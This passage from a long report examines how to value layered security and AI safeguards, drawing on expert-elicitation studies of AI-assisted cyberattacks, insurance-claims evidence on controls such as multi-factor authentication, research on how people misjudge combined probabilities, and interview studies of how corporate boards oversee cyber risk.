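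These rules keep a company from claiming too much, but they can undervalue a safeguard that is only partly independent. Yang's second judge would save about $5 million a year in the $100 million example, but an analyst who applied the rules strictly would give it no credit. That strictness makes sense for deciding whether a plant is safe to run, but much less sense for a committee deciding whether the judge is worth its price.

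The very low frequencies that chemical engineers calculate also depend on hazards starting rarely. An assistant on a public website may face 10,000 hostile attempts a year. If each attempt had to pass the same three layers, the retailer should expect one harmful event a year instead of one in 100,000 years. Human attackers also look for the operator's weak points, a problem that doesn't arise with a petrol tank.

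### Expert estimates of AI risk

A developer worried that its model will help criminals or terrorists has much less history to draw on than the retailer, which can at least count attempts on its own website. SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, has tried to make up for the missing data by asking experts what a model's test results imply for real attacks.

In the pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) considered one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group tries to create malware and use it against a large company. They told cybersecurity experts that the criminals had a 25 percent chance of success at this step without AI. They then showed the experts five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five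 and a half hours to solve these five tasks. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that was the hardest task their AI model could solve. The experts worked in two separate groups and revised their estimates after a discussion.

For the hardest task, the experts in one group gave final estimates of 70, 70 and 75 percent, while both experts in the other group gave 38 percent. The five estimates average about 58 percent, a figure that none of the experts gave. The higher group thought that a model able to solve such difficult problems would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The lower group thought that real malware development is much messier than an exercise, and that using a model well is a rare skill.

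The disagreement has a large effect on a safeguard's estimated value. The experts assumed that the criminals had full access to the model's abilities, which a developer's safeguards are supposed to prevent. Suppose a safeguard denies access to half of the criminal groups that try, leaving them with a 25 percent chance of success. If the chance with access is 70 percent, as the higher group of experts estimated, the safeguard lowers the average chance of success by 22.5 percentage points. If it is 38 percent, the reduction is only 6.5 points, less than a third as much.

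*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from SaferAI, models nine complete cyberattack scenarios, from phishing to espionage. It calculates the risk in each scenario by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. Like FAIR, the method uses ranges and simulation, and it can produce estimates such as "a 10 percent chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year".

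The researchers invited 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, required 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds, so the researchers used human experts for that scenario only. For the others, they used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps multiplied, so in some cases the human experts' estimate of how much AI would increase total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

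The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities grew as the AI became more capable. Some gave wide ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as one would hope, but others hardly did.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised the estimated risk. In the other two it seemed to lower the risk, partly because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those used for attacks without AI. Cutting off the high values lowers the average, as it would in the retailer's example. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their models also leave out any response by defenders. A developer can use the models to help estimate the size of the threat, but would have to add its own safeguards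 to estimate how much they reduce the risk.

### Objections and replies

The most common complaint about such figures is that people make them up and then report them to two decimal places. The complaint is partly justified. Patil's estimate for a government chatbot varied tenfold with the assumed correlation, and a reader who saw only one result would not have known how much it could change. The usual remedy is to give a range for each input, but this helps only if the analyst carries those ranges through the calculation and reports the result as a range too.

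Calibration is meant to make the ranges reliable. An estimator is well calibrated if about nine in ten of her 90 percent ranges contain the true value, and people can improve with practice on questions whose answers are known. A company needs at most a year to check its estimate of the number of attempts on a website, but it can't check an estimate of one event in 100,000 years. It can test whether each layer fails about as often as assumed, but the claim that the layers fail independently would remain largely untested, and that claim matters most for rare events.

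Risk assessments without numbers still depend on uncertain judgements. Cox notes that two users of a risk matrix may give the same risk opposite ratings, without showing the judgements behind them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues argue that a prediction that AI will increase damage "significantly" is very hard to prove wrong. If somebody predicts a tenfold increase and yearly losses hardly change, the organization knows it must revise the model. A decision made without figures also implies an estimate. A board that refuses, perhaps rightly, to spend $250,000 a year on analysts to prevent a $2 million incident is acting as if the analysts would lower the incident's yearly probability by less than 12.5 percentage points.

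The hardest objection to answer is that the person who asks for the money often supplies the estimates. In the retailer's example, the analysts save about $606,000 a year on average and cost $250,000. If every successful attempt cost exactly $100,000, they would save only about $227,000, and the retailer should cut them. The decision therefore depends largely on how expensive the worst incidents could be. The CISO has less evidence for the range of incident costs than for any other input, and could widen it without anyone noticing. A committee that doubts the result should get a second estimate of that range from somebody who has nothing to gain from the request, but it doesn't need to check every input.

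## Evidence on which safeguards reduce losses

A committee that distrusts the CISO's estimates may ask whether the same safeguards have reduced losses at other organizations. AI safeguards have hardly any track record, but conventional computer security has a longer one, which gives an idea of how much an advocate can truthfully claim.

In the broadest review, *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), Woods and Seymour looked for studies that compared an organization's security controls with what later happened to it. The data had to come from real systems facing real attackers, and the outcome had to matter to the organization as a whole, which ruled out tests of whether an antivirus program recognizes a particular virus. They excluded studies from before 2017, which left 18, eleven from industry and seven from universities, with 128 variables between them.

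The industry studies mostly counted insurance claims or ransomware incidents. Academics rarely get such data and tend to count infected devices or phishing sites, which may never cost anyone money. But no outside reviewers checked the industry studies, and a vendor is unlikely to publish evidence that its own product fails. The review's two authors had ties to an insurer, although they declared no conflict of interest. This matters because insurers and brokers supplied most of the evidence. It is less worrying than a tie to a vendor would be, because an insurer loses money if it is wrong about what prevents claims.

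The best predictor of incidents was an organization's attack surface, meaning everything an outsider can reach and try to break into. The second best was how quickly staff install security updates. Woods and Seymour found little evidence for any particular product, and concluded that how an organization runs a control seems to matter more than whether it has one.

### What a large effect can mean

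The largest effect among firms' controls comes from *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 study by Marsh McLennan, a group that includes insurance brokers. Its analysts matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of claims and warnings of possible claims. For each question, they took the share of firms answering "no" that had an incident and divided it by the same share for firms answering "yes". A score of 2 means firms without the control were twice as likely to have an incident.

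| Control | Score | Firms that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings (hardening) | 5.58 | 96% |
| Management of administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on computers | 2.23 | 82% |
| Fixing high-severity flaws within a week | 2.19 | 24% |
| Yearly phishing tests for staff | 1.76 | 89% |
| Fixing critical flaws within a week | 1.57 | 53% |

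Only 4 percent of firms lacked hardening. If the study's overall incident rate of 9.6 percent applies to the firms that answered this question, about 45 percent of those without hardening had an incident, compared with 8 percent of the rest. In a sample of a thousand firms, the 45 percent figure would be based on 18 incidents at 40 firms. Firms that neglected such a common safeguard had probably neglected other things too.

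The two scores for fixing flaws suggest the same problem. Fixing critical flaws quickly scores lower than fixing less severe ones quickly, even though critical flaws are more dangerous. The most likely reason is that firms that fix even the less severe flaws within a week are careful about everything.

A control that does nothing can score well in this way. Suppose half of all firms are well run and have a 5 percent chance of an incident each year, while the other half are badly run and have a 20 percent chance. If 90 percent of the well-run firms and 30 percent of the badly run ones have bought a useless control, about 9 percent of firms with it will have an incident each year, compared with 18 percent of firms without it. The control scores 2.1, nearly as high as some of the real controls in the table.

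Tajalizadehkhoob, Van Goethem and colleagues (2017), in *Herding Vulnerable Cats*, caught an error of this kind in their own data. They counted phishing sites at 1,259 web hosting companies. Companies with more outdated website software had more phishing, but when the researchers accounted for how many sites used that type of software in any version, the relationship reversed, and more outdated copies went with slightly less phishing. The software had attracted attackers whatever its version. The researchers don't conclude that old software is safe, because a pattern among hosting companies may not hold for individual websites.

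Size mattered far more than any of this. Woods and Seymour report that in the study, the number of domains and internet addresses a company managed explained 71 percent of the variance in abuse, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only 3 percent more. The 3 percent measures how well security explains the differences between companies. A safeguard that every company has explains none of those differences, however much harm it prevents, so the result does not prove that security spending is pointless, though a finance director could read it that way.

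A CISO who cites Marsh McLennan can tell the board that firms without hardening were more than five times as likely to have an incident. The study doesn't show that hardening will cut the company's own incidents by that factor, and the 96 percent of firms that already have hardening don't need to buy it.

### The puzzle of multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, in addition to a password. Meyer, Burt and Romero (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied Microsoft business accounts that had shown suspicious activity. MFA cut the risk of compromise by 99.22 percent, and by 98.56 percent for accounts whose passwords had leaked. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells the product. But in Marsh McLennan's data, MFA scored only 1.44, the lowest of the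 eleven controls that Woods and Seymour list from that study.

MFA appears last partly because of how Marsh McLennan presented its results. It published its ten highest-scoring questions, then added MFA to explain why such a well-known control was missing from the list. Any other control from outside the top ten would also have appeared last if added this way.

Marsh McLennan attributes the gap between 99 percent and 1.44 to incomplete rollout, and a hypothetical firm shows how much that could matter. Suppose the firm has 1,000 accounts, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of compromise in a year. The chance that an attacker gets into at least one is 63 percent. If MFA covers every account and is as effective as Microsoft's figure suggests, that chance falls to 0.8 percent. If the firm leaves out 100 accounts, the chance is about 10 percent, and it could return to 63 percent if the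 attackers who fail on the protected accounts all turn to those 100.

Marsh McLennan's evidence for this explanation is weaker than the arithmetic. The questionnaire asked whether firms used MFA for remote logins, for administrators and for the most sensitive data. Individually, these measures scored 1.25, 0.85 and 0.84, while answering "yes" to all three scored 1.44. The analysts infer that MFA works only when firms use it broadly. But the 0.85 score covers every firm that used MFA for administrators, including those that used it everywhere, so it doesn't isolate firms that protected only their administrators. Taken literally, it would mean that MFA for administrators makes incidents more likely. Comparing the incident rates of firms with none, one, two and all three of the measures would be a much better test, but the analysts didn't publish those rates.

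Better evidence on coverage came two years later for a different control, endpoint detection software. According to Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), each additional 25 percent of laptops and workstations with the software was associated with a 10 percent lower likelihood of a breach. Phishing-resistant MFA was associated with a 9 percent lower likelihood than other MFA. Nearly all the firms had some form of MFA by then, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), so simply having it could no longer distinguish them.

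Another possible explanation is that Marsh McLennan's clients are larger than average and attract more skilled attackers. Woods and Seymour cite a study of Google accounts in which MFA tied to a device stopped 94 percent of phishing attacks but only 76 percent of targeted ones.

Differences between firms could also distort the score in either direction. Woods and Seymour describe a study in which 69 percent of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81 percent of those without. MFA doesn't restore locked files, so firms that have it are probably better prepared in general. That would make MFA look more effective than it is and make the puzzle harder to explain. But banks and other frequent targets may adopt MFA because criminals attack them so often, which would make it look less effective. Marsh McLennan tested each control without adjusting for any other difference between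 firms, so its score could contain both errors.

The two results may be compatible, because MFA protects only the login. If three in ten incidents began with a stolen password and MFA stopped 99 percent of those, it would prevent about 30 percent of all incidents. Its score would then be 1.42, almost exactly what Marsh McLennan found. Some incidents must begin with a stolen password, but three in ten is an assumed share, and neither study measured the actual one.

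Advocates of either view can cite a respectable ranking. *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, from Indiana University's cybersecurity research centre (CACR), scored safeguards by how many of three trusted studies named them. Multi-factor authentication accounts for three of its top twelve. One of the three studies was Microsoft's, and counting mentions doesn't measure how much harm a safeguard prevents.

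### Why separate results don't add up

The value of a stack can't be reliably calculated by combining scores like these, because firms that have one control tend to have the others. Marsh McLennan warns against adding or multiplying its scores for this reason. Multiplying its ten highest gives almost 2,000, which would mean that even if a firm with none of the ten controls were certain to have an incident every year, a firm with all ten would expect one only about every 2,000 years. The average firm in the study had seven of the ten and an incident about once a decade.

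In *Using Threat Intelligence to Assess the Effectiveness of Cybersecurity Controls*, the insurer Canopius calculated the share of observed attack techniques that each of six common controls protects against. It added these shares to get a combined protection level of 96 percent in 2019 and 48 percent in 2023, and noted that it had not adjusted for overlap. The best single control covered 34 percent in 2019 and 18 percent in 2023, and the combined level would be no higher if the other five covered only techniques that this one already handled. The data aren't enough to determine where the true level falls between these extremes. Canopius attributes the decline to attackers who learned to avoid the controls that insurers had begun to require.

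Marsh McLennan compared firms that had a control with firms that didn't, regardless of what other controls each firm had. The control's score therefore depends partly on which other controls the firms in the sample happened to have. Even if measured perfectly, it would be the wrong number for a budget, because it measures neither the control's value alone nor the value lost by removing it from a particular stack. Scores from different studies are harder still to combine, because one study may count hijacked accounts, another claims and a third the cost of each breach.

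Security staff know that controls interact. Axon, Erola and colleagues (2021) surveyed 30 practitioners and interviewed seven for *Practitioners' Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness*. One interviewee said that training staff to notice attacks helps only if somebody can act on their reports, so the two are complements. The same person regarded defences at the edge of a network as a partial substitute for security on each computer. Another said that when controls fail, in exercises or real attacks, several have usually failed together. Yet most respondents rated every one of 20 standard controls effective, so their ratings do little to help a committee choose between them.

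One study in Woods and Seymour's review measured a set of controls together. Researchers asked firms in Israel which controls they used and whether they had been attacked in the past year. Using six easy controls together, including MFA, prompt updates and encryption, was associated with a fall in the share of firms attacked from 80 to 42 percent. The answers are self-reported, and better-run firms may again account for some of the difference. Still, the figure covers the whole set, so it can help a committee decide whether to buy all six controls, though not which ones to drop.

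### How to measure a combination

A staged rollout avoids the problem of well-run firms by assigning the safeguard at random. The retailer could keep its two analysts working everywhere and switch on the filter one region at a time, in random order. Regions that got the filter early would otherwise differ from the rest only by luck, so the difference in losses would show how much the filter adds to the analysts' work.

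Serious losses are rare, so testing whether a control reduces them takes a large trial. If 9.6 percent of unprotected firms have an incident each year, a trial would need about 1,400 firms in each group for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect of a control with a score of 1.44. An insurer could perhaps arrange that, but the retailer would have to count something more frequent, such as abusive conversations that reach a customer.

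A removal test measures value on removal directly. In a random 1% of conversations, the filter could record its verdict without blocking anything, while the analysts work as usual without knowing which conversations were chosen. The share of abuse they catch in those conversations shows how well they would do without the filter. No company should do this where a single miss could be disastrous. The retailer could instead test the protection of customer records with the records of invented customers.

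Controlled exercises allow riskier tests because nothing real is at stake. Di Tizio, Massacci and colleagues (2023) propose estimating the risk of compromise from experiments in cyber ranges, which are practice networks, and in capture-the-flag contests, where teams try to break into a system. Erola, Axon and colleagues at Oxford had already used such a contest to study security controls in *Control effectiveness* (2021). To evaluate a stack of three safeguards, organizers could build all eight combinations and randomly assign teams to them. Comparing the full set with each pair would show how much protection is lost when each safeguard is removed, at least against attackers as skilled as the contestants. However, contestants have no reason to fear punishment, so an exercise would not measure any deterrent effect of monitoring.

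Insurers could also look for combinations in the claims they already hold. If A and B equal 1 for firms that have each safeguard and 0 for firms that don't, a simple model of the probability p of a claim is

ln(p) = k − aA − bB + dAB

plus terms for size, industry and other differences. Here a and b measure what each safeguard does without the other, and d is the interaction term. If d is zero, the effects multiply, as they would for safeguards that fail independently on one path. A positive d means that the pair prevents less than multiplication predicts, which is what overlap would produce.

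Estimating d requires firms that have neither safeguard, and there may be almost none. In Marsh McLennan's data, 4 percent of firms lacked hardening and 11 percent lacked yearly phishing tests. If the two gaps were unrelated, only about four firms in a thousand would have both. Marsh McLennan's published 2025 findings don't solve this, because they cover one control at a time. They also include a new version of the ransom puzzle. Firms that rehearse their response to a breach were 13 percent less likely to have a serious incident, even though a rehearsal takes effect only after attackers have got in. Marsh McLennan suggests that planning encourages better habits and better use of other controls. If so, some of the reduction attributed to rehearsals is due to other safeguards.

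### What is missing for AI

Laboratory tests of combined AI safeguards, such as Yang's, measure which harmful cases get through, but not what organizations lose. Insurance claims data could eventually show those losses, since insurers have begun to cover AI failures, but companies have used chatbots and agents widely for only a few years.

Insurers may not need a long history to learn which safeguards reduce losses. Woods and Seymour point out that two of the insurers with useful evidence on computer security were less than eight years old, and Marsh McLennan needed only one year of claims. Those companies had thousands of claims or detailed answers about their customers' controls. An AI insurer would need to ask every customer the same questions about filters, monitoring and access limits, and then wait for enough losses. If one unprotected firm in a hundred had a serious AI loss each year,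 detecting the effect of a safeguard with a score of 1.44 would take about 14,000 firms in each group, ten times as many as in the earlier example.

Public databases of AI incidents draw largely on press reports and can't replace such data. They can show a committee what kinds of harm occur, but they list only failures. To learn whether filters help, a researcher also has to know how many companies had a filter and suffered nothing. Press reports also seldom mention which safeguards were running when an incident occurred. Still, even a modest list can be useful. Woods and Seymour describe an academic who collected press reports of ransomware victims and made the list public, and several studies followed. They recommend that public agencies, which can see more than the press does, keep a better version.

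AI safeguards also change faster than claims accumulate. Marsh McLennan's first study, published in 2023, used claims from 2020 and 2021. Its analysts noted that newer tools had already replaced one kind of security software they had tested. Anthropic rewrote the biology filter of Fable 5 about two months after launch, so a claims study with a two-year delay would describe filters no longer in use.

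Findings about general practice should last longer. Reducing the attack surface and installing updates promptly have been standard advice for decades, and they still come first in Woods and Seymour's ranking. For the retailer, the nearest equivalents are probably strict limits on which records the assistant can open and quick fixes when someone finds a new way past the filter. A CISO who uses this argument should say that it relies on an analogy.

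Meanwhile, the retailer can record, for each abusive message it learns of, which safeguards were running, which version of each, and which ones caught it. This record will omit most of the messages that every safeguard missed, because nobody notices those unless a customer complains. To estimate how often abusive messages get past every safeguard, the CISO would have to plant test cases and count how many get through.

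## How boards judge cyber risk and partial protection

Suppose the retailer's CISO plants the test cases and tells the board that the filter and the analysts together miss 2 percent of abuse. The directors may still misjudge that figure. Experiments show that people overreact to small chances of failure, and interviews suggest that many boards can't check what their security staff tell them.

### Insurance that may not pay

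A safeguard with a known miss rate resembles an insurance policy that usually pays. Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997), in *Probabilistic Insurance*, asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a $125,000 house with a 1-in-200 chance of catching fire each year. The median student would pay $700 a year for full cover. The median fell to $500 for a policy with a 1 percent chance that the insurer would refuse the claim after a fire. The researchers told other groups the price of full cover and asked how much they would pay for a policy with the same 1 percent chance of refusal.

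| Respondents | Risk | Full cover | Cover with a 1% gap | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 students | $125,000 house | $700 | $500 | 29% |
| The same students | $250,000 house | $1,300 | $900 | 31% |
| 144 students | Car | $100 | $70 | 30% |
| 75 money managers | International investment | $1,000 | $750 | 25% |

The gap makes a policy worth about 1 percent less on average, so someone who would pay $700 for full cover should still pay about $693. Ordinary risk aversion doesn't explain a much larger discount. Wakker and colleagues calculated the right discount for 20 hypothetical buyers, some extremely averse to large losses, and it never exceeded 1.4 percent.

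They explain the result with prospect theory, a model of how people actually choose between risks, in which people give small probabilities too much weight. In one version, a probability p gets the weight

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.65).

A fire has a probability of 0.005 and gets a weight of 0.052. A fire that the insurer refuses to cover has a probability of 0.00005 and gets a weight of 0.012. The uncovered fire is only 1 percent as likely as a fire but has 23 percent of the weight, so the formula predicts a discount of about 23 percent.

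Most AI safeguards miss far more than 1 percent of cases. The surveys didn't cover larger gaps, but the same formula gives a discount of 46 percent for a 10 percent gap and 57 percent for a 20 percent gap. If the formula holds for gaps this large, people would value cutting a miss rate from 1 percent to zero about twice as much as cutting it from 20 to 10 percent, although the second cut prevents ten times as much loss. A vendor who hints at complete protection therefore has a large, undeserved advantage.

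Wakker and colleagues point out that every real insurance policy has some chance of not paying, because of exclusions, fraud or the insurer's bankruptcy, and that sellers rarely mention it. A CISO who is honest about the filter's miss rate may lose funding to a colleague who wants a second warehouse and hasn't estimated the chance that it will stand half empty.

How the CISO describes the gap could matter as much as its size. Wakker and colleagues asked 57 MBA students at the University of Chicago about two insurance policies that are worth the same on average. The median student would pay 95 percent of the price of full cover for a policy certain to pay 99 percent of any claim, but half the price of full cover for a policy with a 99 percent chance of paying in full.

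Many safeguards fit the second description better. If the retailer gets 10,000 abusive messages a year and the stack misses 2 percent of them, about 200 will get through, and usually between 170 and 230 if the misses are independent. The CISO can fairly say that the stack stops 98 percent of abusive messages, as long as the CISO also warns that a new jailbreak could let many through at once. A developer worried about a single catastrophic misuse can't say this, because one attempt either succeeds or fails. Calling a 2 percent chance of catastrophe a 98 percent reduction in harm would hide from the board that it has to decide whether to accept that chance.

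The money managers' answers suggest that working with financial risk doesn't remove this aversion. Wakker and colleagues treat insurance that may not pay out as typical of most protective action, such as burglar alarms, medical check-ups and new tyres. But all the questions were hypothetical, and the respondents answered alone, without seeing a calculation. A board that sees the expected losses worked out may choose better. The surveys are good evidence of a director's first reaction, but much weaker on what a committee would decide after an hour's discussion.

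### Combined probabilities

A board also has to understand how several miss rates combine. Maya Bar-Hillel tested how people judge combined probabilities in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) by offering them a choice of bets. One bet was to draw a red marble from a bag that was half red. Most people preferred to bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, putting the marble back each time, although the chance of that is only 48 percent. They also preferred the 50 percent bet to one on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10 percent red, although the chance of that is 52 percent. People's estimates stayed too close to the probability of a single draw.

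Harm gets past a stack of safeguards only if every safeguard misses it. If A, B and C independently miss 20, 30 and 40 percent of cases, all three together miss only 2.4 percent. A director who hears the individual rates will probably guess a much higher joint rate and undervalue the stack. Separate routes and repeated attempts lead people to make the opposite error and underestimate the risk. If a company has ten entrances, each with an independent 5 percent chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is about 40 percent, and most people would guess less.

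A guess can sometimes be more accurate than a calculation. For the two AI judges in Yang's tests, a director who guessed a joint miss rate of 5 percent would have been much closer to the actual rate than an analyst who multiplied the separate rates, but only because two mistakes happened to cancel.

Bar-Hillel's bets had nearly equal odds, so they show the direction of the error better than its size. Executives are probably as prone to it as anyone else when they combine figures in their heads. A CISO who has measured the joint miss rate can easily prevent the error by giving the board that figure and putting the separate rates in an appendix.

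### Attention after an incident

Even when a figure for prevented losses is correct, nobody saw those losses happen. In a 2009 study comparing US disaster spending with election results, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one. This finding is weaker evidence about boards than the insurance surveys are, because directors have a duty to oversee the company and can demand a report, while voters have little reason to study flood defences.

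Interviews nevertheless suggest that directors' attention also follows incidents. For *Inexpert Supervision* (2025), Lowry, Vance and Vance interviewed 20 company directors, 11 executives responsible for security and seven consultants who advise boards. Several chief information security officers (CISOs) said they received more questions after a breach at another company made the news. One director with a security background said that boards treat the briefing as a compliance exercise until someone hacks the company, and then want every detail. Some participants said this interest fades with time. A CISO whose safeguards work well may therefore find it harder to justify spending on them.

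### Oversight without expertise

Five of the 20 directors had cybersecurity expertise, a much higher share than on most boards. Lowry and colleagues checked the disclosures of 1,000 randomly chosen US listed companies and found that only 14.7 percent reported a director with cybersecurity or related skills, while all reported a financial expert. The sample came from a 2019 list, but a 2023 count of the S&P 500 found a similar share, 12 percent.

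Directors with and without expertise did much the same things. They received the CISO's report, heard from outside consultants, took training and asked questions. But most of the security executives and consultants said the two groups asked very different questions. Non-experts tended to ask how the company was doing, or whether an attack in the news could happen to it. Some took questions from lists that professional bodies publish. One consultant said that anyone can look up the first question, and that expertise shows in the second, third and fourth, which depend on how the CISO answers.

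Lowry and colleagues call oversight symbolic when directors follow the accepted practices but lack the knowledge to make them effective. Most of these directors believed they were doing the job properly, so the researchers doubt that stronger incentives, such as fear of lawsuits, would help much.

Two directors who volunteered for extra work show the difference. One had a technical background and persuaded the board to commission an independent review. The company's CISO later said that neither the review nor the system for tracking improvements would have existed otherwise. The other director had no technical background and met the security executives regularly to discuss the issues in depth. The company's chief information officer described these meetings as three to four hours of training for the director.

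A board that depends on its CISO for training often also lets the CISO set the terms of oversight. CISOs told the researchers they had explained to boards what a good security programme looks like, how much progress to aim for and what the reports should contain. One gave the board a list of questions to ask. The retailer's finance director would also be letting the CISO set the terms by asking which figures show whether the analysts are worth their salaries.

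The CISO may also leave out or soften bad news in the reports. Only about a third of the non-expert directors considered this a concern, compared with four of the five experts and 12 of 16 executives and consultants. In a further survey of 33 CISOs, the median respondent thought that 40 percent of CISOs filter their reports to make themselves or their superiors look better. Only 2 percent of those invited took part, so this estimate is rough at best. One CISO described a superior who refused to show the board measures that made the security spending look inefficient. A board needs such measures to decide whether it can drop a safeguard.

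One of the non-expert directors objected that a CISO has an incentive to report a bad audit because it helps justify more funding. That is probably true before the board approves the money, but afterwards bad results reflect poorly on the CISO who spent it. A board that can't judge the reports could therefore hear too much about the danger when it is deciding on funding and too little about failed safeguards later.

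The study is much better evidence of what people believe than of how well boards perform. Lowry and colleagues did not test which directors would notice that a report had been filtered, or compare losses at companies with and without expert directors. The participants also had interests to protect, as the researchers acknowledge. Experts value expertise, and directors without it would rather not call themselves unqualified.

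| Opinion | Non-expert directors | Expert directors | Executives and consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise substantially affects directors' questions | 3 of 13 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 13 |
| Effective oversight needs expertise | 5 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 12 of 16 |

The non-experts had interests at stake, but they also argued that a board's job is to exercise broad judgement, that technical knowledge soon goes out of date, and that the other directors might leave everything to a lone expert. Most added that a board can hire consultants. Several experts replied that directors who can't judge a security programme will struggle to judge a consultant's work on it. That reply is hard to answer in the case of layered safeguards, because a consultant could test each one competently and never mention that they all miss the same cases.

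### Risk as a budget question

Boards can assess the cost of safeguards even when they can't assess the safeguards themselves. Opdenbusch, Hielscher and Sasse (2025), in *Where Are We On Cyber?*, interviewed 18 senior people from large UK organizations in the first half of 2021. Six were executives, four were non-executive directors (board members who don't run the company), five were chief information security officers and three were consultants. Eleven of them said that boards' only real decision about cybersecurity was how much to spend.

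One CISO reported that the directors always asked, "Are we giving you enough money?" Another had to explain to directors that the security team needed less money and more challenging questions. Opdenbusch and colleagues conclude that non-executive directors are satisfied as long as the CISO and executives tell them the company is investing enough.

A company can spend enough on security and still be poorly protected. It might be paying for three safeguards that miss the same attacks, or blocking only two of three separate routes an attacker could take.

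Some participants said that non-executive directors avoid technical questions partly because they fear revealing how little they know. One non-executive director thought that a security chief facing such a board could get away with a lot by blaming the budget. Another, who did ask detailed questions, noticed that the company began sending more technical people to the meetings.

Boards also have little time. One director estimated that a board has 16 hours a year to oversee the whole company. Another imagined having two minutes for security, enough to show on a chart which lines are too low, say what it would cost to raise them, and ask the board to endorse that sum. Two minutes is too short to explain why a filter and two analysts together are worth less than the sum of their separate values. All the participants said that risk or audit committees do most of the detailed work, and boards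 usually follow their recommendations. A CISO with a complicated request should therefore make the full case to the committee.

Seven participants spoke of "risk appetite", the amount of risk an organization is willing to accept, but none explained how a board sets it for cybersecurity. Without a stated limit, nobody can say whether the residual risk is acceptable, so people judge by the size of the budget instead. Opdenbusch and colleagues suggest that boards decide more concrete matters, such as the longest outage the company could tolerate after an attack or the countries in which it may store data. Directors can decide these without technical knowledge, and the CISO then knows what the safeguards have to achieve.

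The sample was small, and the interviews took place before companies had widely adopted chatbots. The researchers found their first participants through contacts of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, so these leaders and their boards may take security more seriously than most.

### A game in which expertise didn't help

One study seems to contradict the case for expert directors. Shreeve and colleagues examined 208 sessions of a tabletop game about security decisions, 44 of which included board members. According to Opdenbusch and colleagues' summary, neither players' backgrounds nor team diversity significantly affected performance.

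Expertise may still help, since the study could have missed a real difference and decisions in a game may be simpler than those in a company. But 208 sessions is many more than a few dozen interviews, and the result is based on what people did, whereas the evidence in *Inexpert Supervision* is mostly what people said about themselves and each other.

The two results could both be right. The experts worried most about executives softening bad news to protect their careers, which doesn't happen in a game whose rules determine what the players learn. Expertise may add little when everyone has the same honest information, but a lot when someone has to notice what is missing from a report. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is correct, a board without an expert could close much of the gap by getting its information from someone other than the person asking for the money.

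### What boards are advised to ask for

The best-known advice for US boards is a handbook from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) and the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group. Its *Principle Five* (NACD, 2026) recommends a report at least every quarter that expresses the main risks as probable financial losses and their likelihood. It also advises directors to examine a few serious scenarios, such as ransomware or the failure of a critical supplier, and to compare the security budget with benchmarks and with the reduction in risk it has achieved.

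This advice is sensible, but it mostly leaves out how safeguards work together. None of the questions *Principle Five* suggests for directors is about whether two safeguards miss the same attacks, or what the company would lose by dropping one. A board that demands to know how much each investment reduces risk can also get very different answers from the same facts, as the returns on safeguard A showed.

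The handbook's sample report, *Example Cybersecurity Board Reporting* (Touhill, 2026), has a similar gap. It proposes a two-page memo and a dashboard, with a heat map of the top five risks and targets for individual controls. For example, more than 98 percent of critical systems should have multi-factor authentication, and fewer than 2 percent of staff should click on a test phishing email. The heat map is a risk matrix, so Cox's objections apply to it, although Touhill also asks for financial figures where possible. Two of the measures, the average times to detect an incident and to recover from one, reflect several safeguards working together. But the company could meet its target for every control without knowing its joint miss rate.

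Dezeure and colleagues recommend that boards follow ten key controls, including backups, prompt updates and limits on users' access. Each control gets a score that combines how widely the company has installed it, whether it is running and how well it works. Although the controls are still scored separately, this is better than a yes or no, since Marsh McLennan's results suggest that partial coverage can waste much of a control's value.

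Touhill also suggests that directors ask themselves whether they can interpret what management tells them about cyber risk. Most of the non-expert directors in *Inexpert Supervision* would probably say yes, but a director would get a more reliable answer by trying to explain management's last report to a colleague.

US regulation mainly requires boards to describe what they do. According to *Inexpert Supervision*, a 2023 rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires public companies to explain in their annual reports how the board oversees cybersecurity risk. The SEC had also proposed that companies disclose their directors' cybersecurity expertise, as they do for financial expertise. Comments opposing this disclosure outnumbered those in favour by nearly two to one, and the SEC dropped it from the final rule.

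A company can therefore satisfy the rule by describing regular reports and meetings, which Lowry and colleagues found to be mostly symbolic on boards without expertise. New York's financial regulator went further in 2023 and required boards to understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it. Two CISOs in the UK study said that regulation made boards more willing to pay attention and provide money, though other participants feared that companies would do only what the rules require.

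### Do financial figures change decisions?

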